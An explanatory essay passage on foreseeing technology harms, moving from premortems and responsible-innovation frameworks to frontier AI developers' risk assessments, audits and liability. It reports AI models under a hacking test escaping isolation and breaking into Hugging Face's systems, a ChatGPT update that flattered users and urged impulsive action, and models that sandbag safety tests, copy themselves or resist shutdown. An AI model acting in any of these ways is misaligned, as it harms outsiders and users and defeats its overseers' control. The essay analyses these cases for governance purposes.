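A premortem that produces thirty percent more reasons could still be worth a few minutes of a team's time. But it has the same limits as other ways of lengthening a list, and it may also distort the team's judgement. Fischhoff's students thought an outcome more probable after reading that it had happened, and a premortem deliberately puts people in a similar position.

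The best-supported benefit of premortems is that they make people less sure of their plans. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that the exercise reduced overconfidence, but also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. Researchers who imagine the harm from their own paper might similarly blame criminals or careless product teams, as some NeurIPS authors did in their impact statements. A leader could counter this by asking for at least one reason for the failure that begins with something the team did.

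### Governing without prediction

Anticipatory governance goes beyond any single exercise. It means building the capacity to notice and respond to a technology's effects early, without relying on predicting them. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, gave the standard account in a 2014 article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*. He uses "anticipation" to mean something closer to preparation, much as people train without knowing what they will one day need to lift. He objected to critics who took the word to mean prediction.

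Guston's version of anticipatory governance has three main parts: foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social scientists into laboratories. Foresight consists mostly of scenarios and similar methods. For public engagement, his centre for the study of nanotechnology helped run a forum in 2008 in which 74 ordinary people at six sites across the United States spent a month discussing technologies to enhance human abilities. They questioned experts and wrote non-binding recommendations.

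Erik Fisher, also at Arizona State, developed the work inside laboratories. He began by spending nearly three years in a University of Colorado engineering laboratory that worked on nanotechnology. He met researchers regularly to discuss whatever decision they were facing, what considerations affected it, what alternatives they had, and what might result. Fisher reported that the conversations made researchers more aware of the social side of their choices and changed how they worked. A larger project later sent ten doctoral students to about 20 laboratories on three continents, usually for 12 weeks each, with similar results.

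This approach suits researchers who, like those Do and colleagues interviewed, have no method for anticipating harms and no time to do it. They don't have to stop work to write an assessment, and they are asked the questions while they can still choose a different material or dataset. The evidence is limited because the people who asked the questions usually also reported the effects, and without comparison laboratories it is hard to know what would have changed anyway. Questions about a current decision are also better at revealing immediate problems, such as a hazardous chemical, than misuse that depends on what strangers do several years later.

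In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten combined these ideas in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. They listed four dimensions:

- Anticipation means asking "what if" questions about a technology's possible effects.
- Inclusion means involving the public and other affected people early.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and motives.
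- Responsiveness means changing direction in the light of what they learn.

Responsiveness is the dimension that impact statements most obviously lack, because authors write them after the research is finished. Stilgoe and colleagues' main example, a British project on cooling the climate, shows what responsiveness can involve. The project planned to send a balloon up one kilometre and pump water to it through a hose, to test equipment that might one day spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The test would have released about a bathful of water.

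The project's funder required an independent panel to approve the test before it could go ahead. In 2011 the panel decided that the team had dealt adequately with safety and legal compliance, but wanted it to do more to explain the project's purpose, examine the technology's possible uses and effects, and find out what the public thought. The funder postponed the test, and in 2012 the team cancelled it, partly because of the lack of rules for such research and partly because of a dispute over a related patent application.

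Supporters can point out that the panel asked what the test would lead to, which an ordinary safety review of a hose and water would not have covered. Critics can reply that a harmless experiment never took place. Macnaghten chaired the panel, so the article isn't an independent evaluation. The case shows that a funder can make money or permission conditional on this kind of thinking, and that a review can have consequences when it happens before the experiment.

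### The objection to speculation

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that much of this imagining was itself harmful. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised ethicists who wrote about the distant possibilities of nanotechnology. He noticed that their arguments often began with an "if" that later disappeared. Someone might write that if brain implants ever allow people to read each other's thoughts, then society must decide now who may read whose. The writer starts with something that may never be possible, then treats it as if it were under way and needed an urgent response.

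Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't use it on implausible futures while real developments go unexamined. Tetlock's results make Nordmann's worry more serious, because people who imagine a possibility in detail tend to come to believe in it. The attention paid to election deepfakes in 2024, at the expense of fake intimate images, is a milder example of misdirected concern.

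The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that probability alone is a poor guide to what deserves attention. An unlikely development may matter more than a likely one if much more is at stake, and people sometimes have to speculate to find out how much is at stake. Scenario writers can also answer that they never claimed their stories would happen, though readers may forget this, especially if a story is good and is labelled hypothetical only in the introduction.

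Nordmann's objection applies to some of these methods more than others. Fisher's questions concern decisions that researchers are already making. Kieslich and colleagues asked about a technology that newsrooms had begun to use, and about a date five years away. The objection applies more strongly to the outer rings of a Futures Wheel. One precaution, in Szilard's manner, is to write beside each scenario what would have to become true first, and to set the scenario aside until then.

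### Keeping the option to stop

David Collingridge's own remedy for his dilemma relies even less on imagining the future. He argued that if nobody can know a young technology's effects, people should make decisions they can easily correct once the effects appear. They should prefer options that are easy to reverse and control, that leave other options open, and that wouldn't be disastrous if the assumptions behind them were wrong. He criticized nuclear power partly because the plants were huge, took many years to build, and had to run for decades to repay their cost, so a country would discover a mistake only after it had committed itself.

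The voice-cloning researcher could apply the same test. If she offers the method as an online service, she can cut off fraudsters or shut the service down, as OpenAI could with GPT-3, but she can do neither once she has published the code. AI companies that release models in stages are partly following this reasoning.

People have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and slow harms often go unnoticed. A service that is easy to shut down in principle can also become hard to shut down once customers, employees and investors depend on it, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Flexibility also has a drawback, since a plant that a company can close at any moment is a poor investment.

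Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He argued that it already is one, because some effects appear only in use, but that usually nobody designs it as an experiment or asks the subjects for consent. His 2016 article, *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, lists 16 conditions for running such experiments responsibly, based on the principles of medical ethics. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. Someone should monitor the effects, contain the risks as far as is reasonable, and expand the experiment gradually. Those in charge must be able and willing to change or stop it. Other conditions concern consent, fairness and the protection of vulnerable people.

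Under these conditions, the voice-cloning team might begin with 50 patients who have lost their speech, ask banks to report suspicious calls, and decide beforehand how many confirmed frauds would end the trial. Deciding in advance matters because after a year, with patients who love the product, the team will be tempted to explain each fraud away.

Consent is much harder to arrange for AI than in medicine, where patients can agree to take part in an experiment and can withdraw. A person whose savings a fraudster steals with a cloned voice never joined the experiment and can't leave it. Most of the victims in Li and colleagues' incidents were likewise harmed by an AI system they hadn't used. Van de Poel partly allows for this by asking that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment and that the people exposed to it have some influence over it.

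### Harms that cannot be undone

Stopping an experiment helps only if it stops the harm. A company can withdraw a drug, but nobody can take back a published result from people who have read it or a model from people who have downloaded it. Deaths are permanent, and an engineered organism may keep spreading after the laboratory closes. Van de Poel asks for harm to be reversible and, where that is impossible, for compensation, but money compensates poorly for a death and cannot make up for an epidemic.

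When a harm can't be undone, people can't wait to see what happens, so they still need foresight, but the question they face is easier. A researcher may have no idea who would misuse her code, or how, but she can be certain that she won't be able to recall it once it's released. The scientists who withheld the botulinum toxin's genetic sequence didn't have to forecast a particular attack to see that they could publish it later but couldn't take it back once they had. They were waiting for an antitoxin, which also gave them a clear condition for publishing.

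Waiting can also cause permanent harm. If a withheld result would have led to a treatment, some patients will die before the treatment appears. Other researchers may publish an equivalent result in the meantime. Irreversibility alone is not enough reason to withhold a result, since every publication is irreversible. The researcher still has to judge whether the worst plausible use is bad enough to justify the delay.

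## What this implies for developers' assessments of advanced AI

Before each release, the companies that train the most capable AI models must decide whether the worst plausible use of a model is bad enough to hold it back. They rely mostly on self-assessment, in which a developer judges the risks of its own model before or during use. A researcher with a voice-cloning paper might spend an afternoon assessing its risks, while a company can assign a whole team, but even a large team can test only for dangers someone has thought of.

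### From a list of dangers to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such procedure in detail. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose the risk areas. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, which could make new dangers appear faster than people can deal with them.
2. Write threat models. A threat model states who or what could cause a harm, and by which steps. In one, a person with only basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological weapon.
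3. Set thresholds. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase a danger that already exists. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of danger.
4. Test the model. Automated tests come first, and experts can follow up with deeper studies such as laboratory trials. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way around refusals.
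5. Add safeguards. A model at the High level needs them before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Some protect against malicious users and others against a misaligned model, one that itself acts against its developers' intentions.
6. Decide. A group of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's top management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board provides oversight.

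OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", by which it means that they should reliably detect whether a model has reached a threshold. Even a perfect test of hacking ability won't reveal a harm that nobody listed in the first two steps. Those steps depend almost entirely on foresight, and most of the later work measures what the company already expects.

OpenAI allows for measurement error by treating each test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to get results from it. There is no similar margin for a danger that nobody listed. OpenAI does keep a second list of dangers that it can't yet measure well or that could undermine its safeguards, such as models that deliberately do badly on safety tests and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown.

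### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. Each of them also excludes some harms.

| Criterion | What it requires | A harm it would probably exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm | One whose causes nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Tests can track how close a model is to enabling it | Unpredictable pay caused by accurate scheduling software |
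| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | A fake intimate image of one schoolgirl |
| Net new | People couldn't do it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Spam for dubious medicines |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate or nobody can repair it | A slow decline in critical thinking |

Hardly any of the cases in incident databases would meet all five criteria. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers smaller harms, and that strict criteria focus attention on the worst ones. This is a reasonable use of scarce specialists, since one engineered epidemic could kill more people than all recorded AI incidents combined. But it means a model can pass every test in the framework and still cause a lot of ordinary harm.

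The criteria also gave OpenAI a reason to stop tracking persuasion, which had been one of its risk areas until April 2025. OpenAI said that the danger didn't fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on rules against political manipulation and on monitoring after release.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected outside experts' reactions to the update. Courtney Radsch, who works on technology policy at several research institutes, objected that persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems came closer to posing them. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change was reasonable because the risk of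 manipulation is hard to evaluate before release.

The unnamed researcher has a point. OpenAI later found that an account's popularity affected the reach of propaganda more than the use of AI did, and a laboratory test can't measure that. However, a company that stops assessing a danger before release also stops producing a record that anyone could compare with later events. OpenAI had thought of this harm but had moved it from a process that could stop a release to one that starts afterwards.

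### How developers differ from authors

A developer has several advantages over a researcher who publishes a paper. It can study its model for months, hire specialists in biology and computer security, and release the model to a few customers first. If it offers the model as an online service, it can watch for misuse and revoke users' access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes learning from use a principle. The company doesn't assume theory can predict every problem, so it releases increasingly capable models and learns from each. "We don't even have all the questions," it adds. This approach doesn't suit irreversible harms, and even with other harms, the public suffers the damage the company learns from.

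A developer also has more to lose from bad news. An author who finds a serious danger may lose a publication, but a company may lose revenue and its lead over competitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would still have to be more careful than the rival. The people making that judgment would work for the company that benefits from relaxing the safeguards.

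The developer's forecasting task is also much harder. A method for cloning voices has a limited number of obvious uses, but people bring almost any problem to a chatbot. By the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an update seriously harmed one user in a million each week, it would harm 500 people a week at that scale, but there would be only about a 1% chance that it harmed anyone in the first week of a trial with 10,000 users.

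AI agents make it even harder to test every use in advance. Neumann and Singh point out that an agent may choose its tools while it works. The developer of the underlying model may therefore not know which other software the model will interact with until someone gives it a task.

### An update that flattered its users

One failure of self-assessment is unusually well documented because OpenAI explained it. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its new framework, the company finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update the following week.

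OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

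The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its guidelines for the model's behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

Some of the expert testers said that the new version of the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers looked good and a small group of users had liked it in a trial. The company later described that decision as "the wrong call".

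The trial was a poor way to settle the question because flattery was likely to improve the result. Users who enjoy praise will probably rate the model well, so its score may rise as the flattery gets worse.

OpenAI had looked for harms and thought of this one, but the people who decided on the release never received the concern in a form that could have led them to stop it. The company also misjudged how people would use the model. It later wrote that many users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Bad advice from a flattering chatbot matters far more to someone in a crisis than to someone choosing an essay title.

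OpenAI wrote its account a week after the release, when it already knew that the testers had been right. It didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence that any one update is harmful. OpenAI has nevertheless promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence is people's impressions.

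OpenAI was able to limit the damage because it controlled the product. It noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The university researchers who wanted to add warnings to their published papers had no such control.

### What companies tell investors

Few developers publicly explain what they had expected before something went wrong. In the United States, securities law provides a partial substitute. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to publish the risks that matter to investors, and may be liable for misleading statements.

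*Whose Risks Count?* draws on 18,229 filings from 328 companies whose AI systems had been involved in incidents. It sorts both the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, filings from before and after the incident could be compared. In 45% of these cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. In another 5%, it did so only afterwards. In the remaining 50%, the company disclosed it neither before nor after.

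Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the press. In 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, hadn't disclosed that type of risk and didn't add it to its next filing.

Companies that list many risks will match some incidents by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents. By luck alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The actual figures were 62% and 1%.

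A company could foresee a harm and correctly leave it out of its filings, so these figures don't mean that companies failed to foresee half of the harms. The legal test for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. People at Alphabet may have known that a change to search results could hurt small news sites, but a few Turkish outlets' losses hardly affect the value of Alphabet's shares. Similarly, disinformation harms the public but gives no individual an easy way to sue.

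Disclosure can also make a company's foresight look better than it was. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Some filings also describe harms that have already happened as risks. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million after the SEC accused it of presenting the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when the company knew it had occurred.

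The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at anticipating harm, but they may also have copied one another's warnings or made their lists of risks longer. The study measures the share of incidents that had been disclosed, which is similar to recall. It doesn't count the disclosed risks that never led to an incident, so it can't show whether precision fell.

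OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the comparison because they didn't file with the SEC. Only Alphabet was linked to more incidents than OpenAI.

The researchers suggest that authorities fine companies for harms to society, which would turn those harms into risks for investors. Companies would then probably disclose more of them in their filings. Fines would also give companies a reason to notice harms early, but only the harms that authorities had thought to punish.

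### A danger OpenAI had prepared for

Developers have also identified some dangers years in advance. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, when its models were far less capable. The 2025 version defined a Critical level for cyberattacks, which a model would reach if, for example, it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

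On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the steps the company took next, including pausing work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and monitoring the model during training and testing. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the level.

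OpenAI deserves credit for foresight here. It had described the danger beforehand, in terms specific enough to test, and it acted when the tests suggested that the model was close. It hadn't predicted when this would happen or how likely it was, but it didn't need a date because its plan set out what to do when a model reached a certain level.

The plan was incomplete, however. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Constantin, the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI had anticipated the danger better than how soon it would need the missing rules.

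### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that admissions of similar incidents followed, including one in which AI hacked an Australian government website.

The 2025 framework warned of something close to the July incident. It said that models with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relied on, which could weaken the company's ability to deal with every other risk. At least some people at OpenAI had therefore considered the possibility of an escape more than a year before it happened.

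The warning was less specific about who might be harmed. It was about OpenAI losing control of its own safeguards and didn't mention a test that damages another company. The same part of the framework required safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use. A test may not count as such use, and people may worry less about tests because they are meant to find danger.

Testing an AI model's hacking ability partly resembles the drug company's experiment with toxic molecules. Testers who want to know what a model can do at its worst have to remove some of its safeguards, which makes the test more informative but more dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models in the July incident had reduced safeguards for this reason. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

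The incident could have resulted from misjudging how likely the isolation was to fail, or from never working out how an escape would affect outsiders. The published documents don't show which, though internal risk assessments from before July might.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It also has its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find weaknesses first. Each model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to the public.

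The company has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce documents of this kind before continuing a certain type of training run for the most capable models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft.

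In a test for listed dangers, a model passes unless the testers find a problem, whereas a safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for thinking that the model is safe. This standard is stricter, but the developer can still leave out a hazard. A developer writing a safety case before July might have argued carefully that nobody could steal the model but said little about whom the model itself might attack.

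OpenAI has since proposed a limit that depends less on naming every harm. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company suggested developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Checking whether people can notice and interrupt unexpected behaviour is easier than predicting it. But monitoring works only if someone recognises a harmful action when it appears. OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own work in September as a reason for common rules.

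### What a second reviewer adds

Outside reviewers could find hazards that a developer missed. How many they find depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose a model has 100 hazards, and the developer and a reviewer each miss 30 of them. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will miss about 30% of the hazards the developer missed, so both will miss about 9. If they miss the same 30, the review will find none of the hazards the developer missed.

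The general rule is to multiply the share of hazards that the developer misses by the share of those that the reviewer also misses:

| Reviewer | Share of the developer's missed hazards that the reviewer also misses | Hazards that escape both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors, full access | 30% | 9 |
| Some shared blind spots, full access | 60% | 18 |
| Independent errors, access to half the relevant material | 65% | 19.5 |
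| Identical blind spots | 100% | 30 |

The third reviewer misses everything in the hidden half and 30% of the rest, or 65% in total. In this example, a reviewer who sees only half the material therefore misses about as much as one who shares many of the developer's assumptions. The loss could be greater if the developer chooses what to show, because it will probably show the parts it understands best, and the hazards it missed may be concentrated in the other half.

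Agreement between a developer and a reviewer can be misleading. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method works for hazards. If the developer and the reviewer each find 70 hazards, and 49 are on both lists, the reviewer found 70% of the developer's hazards. If their errors are independent, the reviewer probably found about 70% of all hazards too, so there should be about 70 ÷ 0.7 = 100 in total. Together the lists contain 91, which leaves about 9 that neither has found.

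But if both have the same blind spots, their lists will be identical. The method will then give an estimate of 70 ÷ 1 = 70 hazards in total, which implies that they have found everything, although 30 are still missing. A long shared list is reassuring only if the two sides worked separately and approached the problem differently. It would help if reviewers wrote their own list before seeing the developer's.

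The arithmetic also holds only if somebody acts on what the reviewer finds. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the update that made its model flatter users, and the company released it anyway.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

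Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

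Transluce's task is the most relevant to overlooked hazards. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will study how well OpenAI's tests capture bad behaviour, including the tests' scope and quality. A review like this before April 2025 might have pointed out that no release test measured sycophancy.

The four organisations have different subjects, so only one or two will be in a position to notice any particular problem, and they shouldn't be counted as four independent chances to catch it. If each of them instead looked for everything and independently missed 30%, fewer than 1 of the 100 hazards would escape all four and the developer. All four mainly study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, rather than harm from models that work properly, such as effects on employment or the news. If OpenAI's list of risk areas has a gap there,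 the pilot probably won't fill it.

The conditions attracted criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which employees they talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over another matter.) The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and thought the four organisations were well chosen, but concluded that it didn't give the employee-like access Altman had promised.

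An earlier outside investigation shows how much access and time matter. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If those agents had the same weaknesses as the models under investigation, the review may also have been less independent than it looked.

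The agreements do give assessors some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo may be unable to publish it, but it can tell readers that this happened. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Readers can then tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and found none or was unable to look.

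Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, so its staff already understand how OpenAI trains its models and can probably do more in four months than newcomers could. But they may also have come to share some of the company's assumptions. A better mix of assessors would include some people who know the models well and others, such as fraud investigators, teachers or psychiatrists, who know the people the models might harm.

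### What the law expects a developer to foresee

A company can end a voluntary pilot whenever it wants, so governments have started to require some outside scrutiny. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. It also lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate the models itself and impose fines.

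The Act repeatedly uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, the makers of those systems will have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The Act's definition of large-scale risk includes foreseeable harm to society as a whole, a kind of harm that companies almost never mention to American investors.

A harm is "reasonably foreseeable" if a competent developer in the same position would have expected it, even if the company itself did not. A company therefore can't excuse itself by showing that it never looked. This removes one advantage of ignorance, because if judges considered only what a company actually knew, its safest course would be not to investigate.

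Courts have long used similar standards, which can be hard to apply. In 1951 the ship Wagon Mound leaked oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding later set the oil on fire, damaging a wharf and two ships. The wharf's owners sued and lost, because the trial judge had found that nobody responsible for the ship could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The ships' owners sued over the same fire and won in 1966. On different evidence, the court decided that a competent engineer would have known there was a small risk, and that this was enough to establish liability because stopping the leak would have been easy.

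The second Wagon Mound judgment suggests that an AI developer doesn't need to show that a harm is probable before taking a cheap precaution. Testing for sycophancy would have been cheap compared with training the model. Halting development for a year is expensive, so it requires stronger evidence.

As incidents become public, more harms become foreseeable. In 2023, a company might have been excused for never having heard of a model escaping from a test, but no developer could plausibly claim ignorance after July 2026. The foreseeability standard gives less protection to the first victims of a new kind of harm, because others learn to foresee it from what happened to them.

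Hindsight is also a problem in court, since judges and juries know what happened and, like Fischhoff's students, may find it hard to ignore.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that the company put growth ahead of safety. If the case produces internal documents, they may show what OpenAI's staff expected before the incidents, which outsiders usually can't find out.

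The prospect of such a lawsuit could make companies more careful, but it could also make employees reluctant to put their worries in writing, because a memo that warns colleagues of a harm is also useful to the lawyers of anyone the harm later affects. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to give a regulator a dated list of expected harms before release, and by treating a frank entry more leniently than a missing one. The list would also let others score the developer's predictions a few years later.
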